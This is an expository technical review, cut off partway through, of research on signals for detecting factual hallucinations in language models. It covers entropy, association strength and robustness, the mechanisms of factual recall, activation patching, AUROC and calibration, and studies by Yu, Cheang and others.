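# Uncertainty, association strength and robustness as signals of hallucination in language models

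## The three signals and how they are tested

A large language model is a program that continues a text by predicting the next word or piece of a word, which it has learned to do from an enormous body of writing. People now use these programs to look up facts. Most of the answers are right, but the wrong ones are written just as fluently and confidently, and researchers call them hallucinations. The term also covers summaries that depart from their source document, but here it means a factually wrong answer given as if it were true.

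Give a model the words "Barack Obama taught law in the city of" and it may well add "Chicago", which is correct. Give it "Barack Obama was born in the city of" and it may add "Chicago" again, which is false, since the city is Honolulu. The pair comes, with a small repair, from Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, who point out that "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" turn up together so often in training text that one learned link can produce either sentence. (Their own true sentence has Obama studying in Chicago. Obama took degrees in New York and Massachusetts, so the link seems to work on people too.)

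The two answers look alike on the page, so experimenters have tried to tell them apart by measuring the model as it answers, without looking the fact up. They have mostly tried three signals. Predictive uncertainty is how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers. Association strength is how closely the model, or its training data, links Obama to Chicago, whether or not the link makes the answer true. Perturbation robustness is the extent to which the answer stays the same when someone rewords the question or disturbs the network. Each signal has a plausible rationale, but not a dependable one. For example, a well-learned fact should have a strong association, but the false answer "Chicago" has one too.

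### How a model recalls a fact

Many of these experiments split a fact into a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Obama", "born in" and "Honolulu". The experimenter writes the subject and relation into a template that ends just before the object, then compares the model's continuation with a database. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, made about 80,000 queries this way. They kept only relations that allow a single object for each subject, so that any answer that differed from the database would be wrong. This format makes answers easy to grade, but the questions are simpler than most that people ask, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge.

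At the gap, the model produces a list of probabilities, one for each token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has about 50,000 tokens. A decoding rule then turns the list into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers.

The model computes the probabilities from the prompt through a few dozen layers. Each token enters as a vector of numbers, called its embedding, which every layer updates. Attention adds information from earlier positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately.

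The usual account of how a fact moves through the model comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. When they stopped the last position of the prompt from attending to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the rest of the prompt lowered the probability by 35 to 45%, and this effect occurred at earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject.

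They also decoded the subject's vector at each layer into vocabulary tokens. For "Iron Man", the tokens from GPT-2 included Marvel, Ultron, armor and Stark. In the later layers, nearly half of the top fifty tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off the early MLPs cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%. In 68.2% of the queries to GPT-2, at least one attention update at the last position had the eventual answer as its top token.

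Yu and colleagues reduce this to two steps. Early layers retrieve many attributes of the subject, and attention in later layers selects the one that fits the relation. A failure at the first step causes what they call an enrichment hallucination, and a failure at the second causes an extraction hallucination.

Geva and colleagues studied only two GPT models and only questions that the models answered correctly, so their experiments cannot by themselves show how errors arise. Newer work supports the second step. *Beyond Importance* (2026) reports an index of how much it matters to swap one late attention block between two prompts. The index fell from 0.067 to 0.014 when the prompts had the same subject but barely changed when they shared only the relation, as expected if the block retrieves information about the subject. The first step seems less general. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers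 Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found that recall relied mainly on early MLPs in GPT and LLaMA models, but that early attention contributed more in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen.

### Uncertainty

The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th possible answer, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Suppose a model is choosing among four cities. If it assigns a probability of 0.97 to one city and 0.01 to each of the others, the entropy is about 0.17, using natural logarithms. If it assigns 0.25 to each, the entropy is log 4, or about 1.39, which is the maximum for four options.

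Entropy does not depend on which answer is correct. It is 0.17 whether the model assigns the probability of 0.97 to Honolulu or to Chicago. Entropy can therefore expose a wrong answer only if a model's probabilities tend to be spread out when it is wrong, which has to be tested by experiment.

Uncertainty can also be measured over either tokens or meanings. Token entropy, one of the baselines in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), uses the next-token distribution directly. It takes little compute, but it counts uncertainty about wording as uncertainty about fact. For example, token entropy rises when a model splits its probability between "Honolulu" and "Hawaii's capital", although both name the same place. Semantic entropy avoids this problem by grouping sampled answers that share a meaning.

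### Association and robustness

Association strength has no standard formula. Yu and colleagues measure it as the inner product of the subject's and object's input embeddings, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. They use the embeddings from before any layer has run and do not include the relation in the calculation.

Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, instead use the training data, counting the passages of up to 1,000 tokens that contain both names in the four-trillion-token corpus behind the open model OLMo-2. They too leave out the relation, because it can be worded in many more ways than a name. They treat a count of zero as a warning, but a positive count is weak evidence that a sentence is correct, since roughly 59 to 68% of the hallucinated sentences that their check missed joined two names that do occur together by the wrong relation.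 "Obama was born in Chicago" is an error of this type. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's `Factual' Predictions* (2022) points out that when the co-occurrence of subject and object drives a prediction, the model is ignoring the relation.

Cheang and colleagues hide the subject by blocking attention from its tokens, then measure how much the output distribution changes. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. A large change means the answer depended on the subject.

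These measures are related. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), models were much more likely to form a simple, linear representation of a relation when its subjects and objects co-occurred more often in the training data. But the measures can give different results for a single answer. In one of Min and colleagues' examples, a model names the mother of the film director Xawery Żuławski as "Anna Żuławski". The two names never occur together in the corpus, so the association measured by co-occurrence is zero. Yet the surname clearly comes from the subject, and hiding the subject would presumably change the answer considerably. None of these measures establishes that the model knows the fact. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) concludes that co-occurrence statistics help with straightforward questions but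 do not support flexible reasoning.

With robustness the variety is greater still, since each measure disturbs something different. Yu and colleagues add random noise to the subject's embeddings, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings themselves, and define the robustness of a wrong answer as the share of noise draws that fail to lift the true object above it. One needs the true object to compute this. So it can describe errors after the fact, but nobody could use it as it stands to flag an answer of unknown truth. (Choe and colleagues use noise of similar size for the opposite purpose: they spoil a right answer, then see which component brings it back when they restore it.)

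*Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2025) places the noise deeper, in the MLP activations of the upper layers, and decodes greedily, so any disagreement among repeated runs must come from the noise. Other researchers reword the question instead of altering the network, then compare the answers or, as in *Bridging External and Parametric Knowledge* (2025), the model's internal states. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) remove a single keyword from the question by replacing its embeddings with an average embedding, then measure how the likelihood gap between the wrong and right candidates changes.

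Suppose noise changes the answer from "Chicago" to "Boston". The original answer is fragile under the repeated-runs test but robust under Yu and colleagues' definition, provided that Honolulu still ranks below Chicago. The tests for different signals can also overlap. Removing a keyword is usually treated as a test of robustness, but it is similar to hiding the subject, which is usually treated as a test of association. Two studies that disagree about "robustness" may therefore have measured different things.

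### Probes, AUROC and calibration

Researchers can also learn a signal from data. They run a model on questions with known answers, save its internal activations, label each answer right or wrong, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations. The probe is often linear, meaning that it compares a weighted sum of the activation values with a cut-off. If it works on new questions, the activations must contain information correlated with correctness.

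It is still unclear what these probes detect. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2024) found directions in the activations that mark whether the model recognises an entity. Pushing the activations along these directions could make a model refuse questions about familiar entities or invent attributes for unfamiliar ones. A probe trained mostly on errors about obscure people could therefore do well by detecting only familiarity. It would then fail to flag "Obama was born in Chicago", because Obama is familiar.

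Entropy measures, probes and other detectors give each answer a score, and researchers usually evaluate those scores with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) defines AUROC as the probability that an error receives a higher uncertainty score than a non-error. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect scoring gives 1.

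Suppose three wrong answers have entropies of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.3, and three right ones have 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. There are nine ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one, and a pair is in the correct order if the wrong answer has the higher entropy. The wrong answers at 2.0 and 1.2 have higher entropy than all three right ones, which gives six correctly ordered pairs. The wrong answer at 0.3 has higher entropy than only the right one at 0.1, which gives a seventh. The AUROC is the share of pairs in the correct order, here 7/9 or about 0.78, which is fairly good.

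The answer at 0.3 is like the "Chicago" example, though, and if every error were like it, the AUROC would be 0.33, which is worse than guessing. So AUROC depends heavily on which errors the test set contains. It also doesn't reflect how common errors are. If a threshold catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 20% of right ones, then among 1,000 answers with ten errors, it would catch eight errors and wrongly flag 198 right answers.

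AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked, so halving every entropy in the example would leave it at 0.78. Calibration is a separate property, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains with a weather forecaster. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. A model that gave 50% confidence to every answer and was right half the time would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUROC of 0.5. A model that gave 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one would be very overconfident about its errors but have an AUROC of 1. Finding that a model is badly calibrated therefore does not settle whether its uncertainty can pick out its errors, and papers on hallucination do not always distinguish the two properties.

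Training affects calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's plots showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training on text, and less so after reinforcement learning.

### What uncertainty had shown by 2026

Researchers were studying the link between entropy and hallucination before ChatGPT was released in late 2022. In *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, Xiao and Wang (2021) trained four image-captioning models and sorted the words they produced by entropy. They counted a word as a hallucination if it named an object or action that did not fit the picture. Among verbs with entropy up to 0.8, the hallucination rate was zero for three models and 3% for the fourth. Above 4.0, the rates were 22% to 44%. In a second task, models turned tables into sentences. Annotators judged 99% of the least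 uncertain sentences faithful to the table, compared with 41% of the most uncertain.

The correlations in captioning were weak, from 0.13 to 0.36, even though that result looks like a strong signal. The two findings are compatible because even in the top band, more than half of the verbs suited the picture. Entropy rises whenever several words would fit. Xiao and Wang note that the formula does not imply a monotonic relation between entropy and hallucination, because the total combines uncertainty among suitable words with probability assigned to unsuitable ones.

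They also split the total uncertainty into an aleatoric part, which comes from the data, and an epistemic part, which concerns the model's weights. They estimated both by training several copies of each model. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual copies. The epistemic part is the entropy of their pooled prediction minus that average, and it reflects disagreement between the copies. For example, if three copies each put 0.98 on a different word out of three, each has an entropy of only 0.11, but their pooled prediction is flat, with an entropy of 1.10, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from disagreement. The epistemic part correlated more strongly with hallucination in all four models (0.27 to 0.36, against 0.13 to 0.30 for the aleatoric part). This is one reason to expect that disturbing a network might reveal errors that don't show up in a single measurement of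 its entropy.

Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 uncertainty estimators on four tasks with three small open models. On short factual questions without documents, the setting closest to "Where was Obama born?", most estimators separated right answers from wrong ones moderately to strongly. On answers that had to stay faithful to a supplied text, many were close to chance, and for one model, answer length alone (AUROC 0.75) beat every estimator. Rankings hardly carried over from one task to another, so a good score on one benchmark is weak evidence that an estimator will do well on another.

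### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues offer a theory of why the errors exist at all, in two parts. The first concerns training on text. Any language model doubles as a classifier of statements: call a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that seldom produced falsehoods would therefore be good at telling valid statements from invalid ones. Formally,

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

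where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements and δ measures miscalibration. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates to one right one, so the middle term is tiny. No pattern lets anyone work out a birthday missing from the training data, so the misclassification rate is high, and a calibrated model must make errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data occur there exactly once, the theory predicts that a model fresh from this stage will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

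The second part explains why later training does not remove the habit. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Under that rule, even a guess with a one in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for abstaining. They propose announcing a confidence target and setting the penalty for errors to match. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

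Hallucinations sometimes look uncertain. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong, so anyone who repeated the question would have noticed. But their argument is about how often models err, and it does not determine the entropy of those errors. The grading rule may even lower that entropy. Suppose a model's evidence gives Chicago a 40% probability, Honolulu 35% and Boston 25%. Sampling in those proportions earns an expected 0.345 points, while always answering "Chicago" earns 0.40. Training that rewards only points therefore favours a model that always gives its best guess, and the entropy of its answers would no longer reflect its uncertainty.

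Not all hallucinations are guesses. Kalai and colleagues also list errors that models copy from false statements in their training text. When the same falsehood appears many times in that text, training does not push the model to spread its probability over other answers.

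## All three signals measured on the same errors

If some wrong answers are guesses and others are well-learned mistakes, their signals should differ. A guess about an unfamiliar company should have a weak association and high entropy, while "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace should have a strong association and perhaps low entropy. Testing this requires measuring several signals on the same wrong answers, and Yu and colleagues seem to have been the first to measure all three that way.

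Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) first released this work as a preprint in March 2024, titled *Mechanisms of Non-Factual Hallucination in Language Models*. The version published at the EMNLP conference that November has a new title, a different set of models and a different rule for sorting the errors. The results for one of the three signals also changed direction between the two versions.

The preprint introduces its main idea with two examples. A model that should have linked Orica, an Australian company, to Australia answered "January". Asked to name a twin city of Toulouse, a model answered "Paris", although the right answers include Atlanta, Bologna and Chongqing. Yu and colleagues think the model retrieved nothing useful about Orica in the first case, but retrieved plenty about Toulouse in the second and then picked the wrong item. The published version calls these errors enrichment and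 extraction hallucinations, while the preprint calls them early-site and late-site, after the layers that seem to cause them.

### The questions and the models

The questions come from ParaRel, a collection of fill-in-the-blank facts introduced in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021). It covers 38 relations, with an average of 8.63 wordings for each. The published version lists twelve of these relations, such as native language, manufacturer and headquarters, with 9,543 entries. At 8.63 wordings each, those entries would give about 82,000 queries, so the 80,000 or so queries are probably around 9,500 facts, each in eight or nine wordings. A single difficult fact could therefore count as an error eight or nine times.

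Yu and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-chat, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, each with six or seven billion parameters, on the queries. The preprint has GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, in place of Pythia-6.9B. All of these models are now outdated, and even the best of them, Llama-2, got only half of the graded queries right.

Yu and colleagues graded a single token, the most probable one that starts with a capital letter, and marked it correct if the true object begins with it. If a model's first choice was "the" and its highest-ranked capitalised token was "Paris", in thirtieth place, they graded "Paris". Some of the "hallucinations" are therefore words that the model would seldom have written. The researchers dropped a query only if none of the model's top fifty tokens was capitalised, which left about 51,000 of the 80,000 queries for Llama-2 and 32,000 for GPT-J.

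ParaRel's answer key also has faults. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (Hagström, Saynova and colleagues, 2023) found that some subjects appear in two entries with different answers, each treated as the only correct one. For example, one games console is produced by Sony in one entry and by Nintendo in another. The paper also found that the possible birthplaces include both Glasgow and Scotland, so a model can be marked wrong for giving the less specific of two true answers. In other entries the subject's name contains the answer, as with the Nokia N9, made by Nokia.

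The preprint guards against some of this by looking up each answer in Wikidata, a public database, and accepting any object listed there. The published version describes no such check and relies on relations that should have only one answer. As a result, its opening figure gives a correct answer, that Vladimir Nabokov was born in Russia, as the example of an extraction hallucination. He was born in Saint Petersburg, but the answer key lists Germany.

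"January" may also be a more reasonable answer than it looks. Several of the enrichment errors that Yu and colleagues print come from templates meant to elicit a country with words like "was formed in". One model completed such a sentence about Korrespondent, a Ukrainian magazine, with "April", and in another example, a band called the Mountain City Four was formed in "December". A month fits this wording even though it isn't a country. The model may have lacked knowledge of the subject, or it may have treated the blank as a place for a date. Hagström and colleagues found that awkward templates made all the models they tested less consistent, which suggests that the wording matters here as well.

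### Sorting the errors by what the model retrieved

Yu and colleagues use the logit lens to decide which step failed. A model ends by turning its final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same operation to a vector from an earlier layer, as though the model had stopped there. Geva and colleagues used a similar kind of decoding to get their list of tokens for "Iron Man".

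Here the vector is the output of an MLP at the last token of the subject. If m is that output at some layer, the score of token t is

score(t) = eₜ · LayerNorm(m)

where eₜ is the vector that the model's last step uses for t, and LayerNorm puts m on a standard scale. Yu and colleagues rank the whole vocabulary by this score at every layer and record the best rank that the true object reaches anywhere. If it gets into the top 1%, they conclude that the model retrieved the object and lost it later, and they call the error an extraction hallucination. If it never does, they call the error an enrichment hallucination. The cut-off is rank 320 for Llama-2 and 502 for Pythia and GPT-J, which have larger vocabularies.

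| | Llama-2 | Pythia | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 25,204 | 10,277 | 8,646 |
| Wrong answers | 25,478 | 31,110 | 23,831 |
| Accuracy | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Enrichment share of errors | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Extraction share of errors | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

For the great majority of correct answers, the true object also reached the top 1% in some layer. By this test, most of Llama-2's errors look like its correct answers at the first step. Cheang and colleagues found a similar resemblance, using a different method, in their work on associated hallucinations.

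The rule is lenient, though, because a model with 32 layers gives the object 32 chances to reach the top 1%. If the rankings were random and independent from layer to layer, an object would pass with probability 1 − 0.99³², or about 28%. Real layers are not independent, and a common name like "London" may rank high for almost any subject. Yu and colleagues do not report how often an unrelated object passes the test, so it is hard to tell how many of the extraction errors passed by chance.

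The lens can also miss information that is there. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it worked reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several later models. In two of those models, its top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. One reason is that a network may encode the same feature differently at different layers, while the lens decodes every layer as if it were the last. Belrose and colleagues' alternative, the tuned lens, learns a separate translation for each layer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) treats it as well established that the original lens is unfaithful in early layers, which is where enrichment is supposed to happen. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend the tuned lens for future work.

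Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J has so many enrichment errors because it lacks general world knowledge. But Pythia answered a smaller share of its queries correctly than GPT-J did, and its share of enrichment errors was less than half as large. The lens may instead work less well on GPT-J. The filter on capitalised tokens, which left each model with a different set of queries, may also have contributed.

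They also apply the lens to attention. At the last token of the prompt, they measure how much more strongly the attention output points towards the true object than towards the average of the hundred tokens that the MLPs had promoted most for that subject. Correct answers score high. Both kinds of error score low, including enrichment errors, where attention had little to select from. The measure separates wrong answers from right ones, but computing it requires knowing the true object.

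### The three-run patching test

A high score in the lens shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Yu and colleagues adapt activation patching to find which parts of the network cause an error.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) explains the standard form of activation patching with landmarks. Researchers run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", and repeat that run with one activation replaced by the saved one from the first. If the answer switches to "Paris", that activation carried information about the Eiffel Tower.

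An earlier variant corrupts the prompt with random noise instead of a new landmark. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) applied it to 1,000 facts that GPT-2-XL completed correctly. Without noise, the model gave the right object an average probability of 27.0%. With noise in the subject's embeddings, restoring the single most effective vector at the subject's last token brought the probability to 19.5%, which recovered much of the loss. The experiment tested what preserves right answers.

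Yu and colleagues start from wrong ones and look for noise that helps. They measure how wrong the model is by the log ratio

y = log [ p(wrong object) / p(true object) ]

which is positive when the wrong object is ahead. The first run uses the original question and saves the activations. In the second, they add noise to the subject's embeddings and keep the draws that lower y. In the third, they keep the noise but put back one activation from the first run. If y rises again, that activation helped to produce the error.

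Suppose that "Paris" has a probability of 0.20 and "Atlanta" 0.01, so y is log 20, or 3.0. Noise changes the probabilities to 0.04 and 0.02, and y falls to 0.7. Restoring one attention output from the first run changes them to 0.10 and 0.01, and y climbs back to 2.3. The effect of that output is 2.3 − 0.7 = 1.6. Averaging such effects over many questions and noise draws gives a map of which layers and positions matter. (The published formula subtracts the y of the first run instead, which looks like a slip, since it would make most effects negative and the published heat maps start at zero.)

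The maps fit the two-step account. In the published version, early MLPs at the subject had the largest effects on enrichment errors, and late attention just before the answer had the largest effects on extraction errors. The preprint also implicates the late MLPs.

The preprint's version of this result is partly circular, however, because it uses patching both to sort the errors and to check the sorting. It classes an error as early-site if the average effect at the first subject token over the lower half of the layers is larger than the average effect at the last prompt token over the upper half. Early-site errors are therefore expected to have larger effects in early layers. The published version avoids this by sorting with the logit lens and checking with patching. For Llama-2 the two rules give roughly similar proportions, with 31.9% early-site errors in the preprint and 22.1% enrichment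 errors in the published version. But the sets of questions differ, and Yu and colleagues do not report how often the rules agree about the same error.

The noise lowered y in about 71% of the draws, but even then it seldom corrected the answer. In those draws, y fell from 11.7 to 2.3 on average. Converted from logarithms, the wrong object went from being roughly 120,000 times as probable as the true one to ten times as probable.

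It is also unclear how much noise was used. The preprint sets its standard deviation at 1, because the 0.15 used in the original experiment on GPT-2-XL was often too small to change the result. The main text of the published version returns to the older rule of three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, but its appendix still gives the value as 1. The amount matters because such methods are sensitive to it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) reports that researchers had recently made little use of noise for this purpose, and that a model can still recover the right completion with slightly less noise than in the original experiment.

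Zhang and Nanda found a deeper problem when they ran the factual test on GPT-2-XL with both kinds of spoiled prompt. Noise produced a peak in the MLP layers two to five times as high as swapping one subject for another did. In a separate task about names, noise made one attention head in a smaller GPT-2 model appear to harm performance, although earlier work had found that the head helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the network into states that ordinary text never produces. They do not dismiss the results from noise, and those results still count as evidence, but the exact layers in Yu and colleagues' maps deserve less confidence than the broad contrast between early and late layers.

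### The numbers for the three signals

Yu and colleagues computed three further measures to check whether the two kinds of error differ in ways that do not depend on the sorting method.

Yu and colleagues calculate association strength, the inner product of input embeddings, once for the true object and once for the wrong one. The inner product depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as their directions, so doubling the length of one doubles the score. The embeddings also represent tokens rather than whole names, and a rare name usually breaks into several tokens. They do not explain how they combine the embeddings in that case. A low score for an obscure subject may therefore reflect how its name is split more than what the model has learned about it.

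Robustness is the share of noise draws that leave the wrong object ahead. It has to be computed over all the draws. The published patching test is meant to keep only the draws that put the true object ahead, and robustness computed over those alone would always be zero.

Uncertainty is next-token entropy.

These are the averages from both versions. The published figures cover all three models together, and the preprint's figures are for Llama-2 alone.

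| | Published: enrichment | Published: extraction | Preprint: early-site | Preprint: late-site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association with true object | 0.47 | 1.17 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Association with wrong object | 0.81 | 1.69 | 0.85 | 2.03 |
| Robustness of the error | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Entropy | 4.54 | 4.76 | 4.39 | 4.17 |

Of the three signals, association differs most clearly between the two types of error. The subject's association with both objects is roughly two or more times as strong in extraction errors as in enrichment errors, and this holds in both versions. This fits the Toulouse and Orica examples, where the embedding of "Toulouse" is already associated with "Paris", but the embedding of "Orica" isn't strongly associated with anything.

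Yu and colleagues also emphasize that in extraction errors the wrong object has a stronger association than the true one, but the same is true of enrichment errors. In the published figures, the wrong object's association score is 1.4 times the true object's for extraction errors and 1.7 times for enrichment errors. Any set of errors should show some such gap if association influences the ranking at all, because errors are by definition the cases in which the model ranked the wrong object higher.

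The robustness results are also consistent across the versions. Perhaps surprisingly, ignorant answers were the more robust ones. After noise, the wrong object stayed ahead 86% of the time in enrichment errors and only 45% of the time in extraction errors. Yu and colleagues suggest that in an extraction error the model has already retrieved the true object and is "one step away" from choosing it, so a small disturbance can be enough to make it do so.

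Part of this may have a simpler explanation. Noise has to lift the true object past the wrong one, which is harder when the true object starts far behind. It probably starts further behind in enrichment errors, because in those errors it never ranked high in the MLP outputs. Yu and colleagues do not report the starting gap for each group. A robustness of 0.86 also does not mean that the model kept answering "January", so these figures are a poor guide to how well later methods will work, since those methods add noise inside the model and count changed answers.

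In both the preprint and the published version, Yu and colleagues write that the model is less certain when it makes enrichment errors, and that this agrees with Xiao and Wang's finding about uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge. The preprint's figures support this, with an entropy of 4.39 for early-site (enrichment) errors and 4.17 for late-site (extraction) errors. The published figures contradict it, because entropy is higher for extraction errors (4.76) than for enrichment errors (4.54). Yu and colleagues seem to have kept the sentence from the preprint after the numbers changed.

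These results don't justify replacing the claim with its opposite. The difference is 0.22 in both versions but in opposite directions, and neither version gives a standard error. The models, the questions and the sorting rule all changed between versions, so we can't tell which change reversed the result. Llama-2 may still behave as it did in the preprint while the other two models outweigh it, but the published version does not give entropy for each model.

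The averaging could also produce the reversal. GPT-J accounts for just over half of the enrichment errors in the published data and about a sixth of the extraction errors. If Yu and colleagues pooled the errors before averaging, the enrichment column mostly describes GPT-J, and the extraction column mostly describes Llama-2 and Pythia. A difference between models would then look like a difference between kinds of error. This problem would not arise if they averaged within each model first, but they do not say which they did. The same doubt applies to the association and robustness rows, although the preprint's figures for Llama-2 alone show differences in the same direction on those rows.

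Both kinds of error have high entropy in absolute terms. If the logarithms are natural, an entropy of 4.54 is equivalent to spreading probability evenly over about 94 tokens, and 4.76 to spreading it over about 117. So on average, the model was not confident in either group of errors. But much of that spread may be unrelated to the fact in question, since a city, a country, a year or "the" could all follow "was born in".

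Neither version of the table has a column for correct answers. The published data include more than 25,000 correct answers from Llama-2, so Yu and colleagues could have computed entropy and association for them. An entropy above 4 would be a useful warning if correct answers averaged 2, but entropy would be almost worthless on these questions if they averaged 4.6. Likewise, an average association of 1.7 with the chosen object means little without the figure for correct answers. Robustness would first need a new definition, since a correct answer has no wrong object to compare it with, though the runner-up might do. The table therefore shows that two kinds of wrong answer differ in association and in this type of robustness, but it cannot show that any of the three signals separates wrong answers from right ones.

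### A detector built from other signals

The preprint does test whether hallucinations can be distinguished from correct answers, but it doesn't use the three signals to do so. Yu and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that turns a weighted sum into a probability, to predict whether GPT-2-XL was hallucinating. Its inputs were 4,800 scores for how strongly different parts of the network affected the answer. These scores are the causal effects from the patching test, but calculated with the log probability of whatever the model answered instead of the ratio between a wrong and a true object, so the detector does not need to be given the correct answer.

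Measuring every effect directly would take thousands of runs for each question, so they approximate each effect by multiplying the change that noise causes in an activation by the rate at which the answer's log probability changes with that activation (the gradient). They chose GPT-2-XL because some calculations ran out of memory on larger models.

The detector was tested on the datasets ParaRel, Natural Questions (real Google searches) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions). Each score is the percentage of answers it classified correctly.

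| Input to the classifier | ParaRel | Natural Questions | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Last hidden state | 62.1 | 56.6 | 50.4 |
| Activations | 67.8 | 62.6 | 52.0 |
| Gradients | 68.8 | 66.1 | 53.8 |
| Gradient × activation | 68.9 | 68.3 | 60.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 69.9 | 67.4 | 53.2 |
| Causal effects | 70.7 | 69.8 | 60.8 |

The causal effects gave the best results on all three datasets, but they beat the best alternative by only 0.8 points on ParaRel, 1.5 on Natural Questions and 0.7 on TruthfulQA. Yu and colleagues conclude that disturbing the model is crucial for finding what causes an error. That seems too strong, because multiplying gradients by activations requires no disturbance and came within two points on every dataset. The drop in accuracy from 70.7% on ParaRel's simple templates to 60.8% on TruthfulQA's misconceptions is more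 important, because those misconceptions are closer to the well-learned mistakes that worry people most. No classifier in the comparison used entropy, association strength or robustness, so it remains unknown whether those signals would have done better or worse.

The published version replaces the detector with a method for correcting the model's errors. Yu and colleagues fine-tune a model on questions it got wrong to strengthen the true answer in the outputs of the MLPs and attention in its middle layers. After this training, Llama-2 answered 47.6% of reworded Natural Questions correctly, compared with 41.8% after ordinary fine-tuning.

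### Missing facts and unreachable facts in newer models

Newer models rarely seem to lack the facts altogether. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply the fact's object when given the passage that originally preceded it, without first writing out any reasoning. They count it as known only if the model also answers four questions about it, two of which are reversed to ask for the subject. To pass each test, the model gets eight attempts and must be right in more than half of the gradable responses.

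The strongest models encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but, without reasoning, could not recall 25 to 33% of them. Obscure facts were nearly as likely to be encoded as popular ones, yet the gap in recall between the two often exceeded 25 percentage points. Letting a model reason before it answered recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known.

The division between missing and unreachable facts differs from the division between enrichment and extraction errors, although the shift towards unreachable facts does resemble the difference between GPT-J and Llama-2. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model that can report that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but cannot name the band that first played there. They would call this a failure of recall because the fact is encoded. But the subject of the reversed question is the Boardwalk club. If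 the early layers retrieve nothing about Oasis from the club's name, the same failure is an enrichment hallucination under Yu and colleagues' rule.

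## Wrong answers recalled in the same way as right ones

Yu and colleagues compared two kinds of wrong answer but gave no figures for right ones. Cheang and colleagues sorted two models' wrong answers into two groups by how much each answer depended on the subject of the question, then compared both groups with the same models' right answers. Wrong answers that depended little on the subject were easy to detect, but those that depended on it heavily were hard to tell from right answers, even for probes trained on such errors.

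Cheang and colleagues posted the work in October 2025 and published a revised version through ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026.

### Sorting errors by hiding the subject

The test consists of 12,293 unfinished sentences built from Wikidata, such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". The missing answer is always a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. Cheang and colleagues chose these relations to avoid some of the faults that affect ParaRel. They left out places, because an answer might name a city, a state or a country, and citizenship, because a model can often guess it from the look of a name. They also kept only people as subjects, since many songs, for example, share a title. They therefore did not test "Barack Obama was born in the city of", although it illustrates their idea well.

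The two models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, are small open models from 2024. Cheang and colleagues decoded greedily and compared each answer with Wikidata, using a larger language model as a judge when the names or dates did not match exactly. LLaMA answered 29% of the questions correctly and Mistral 27%.

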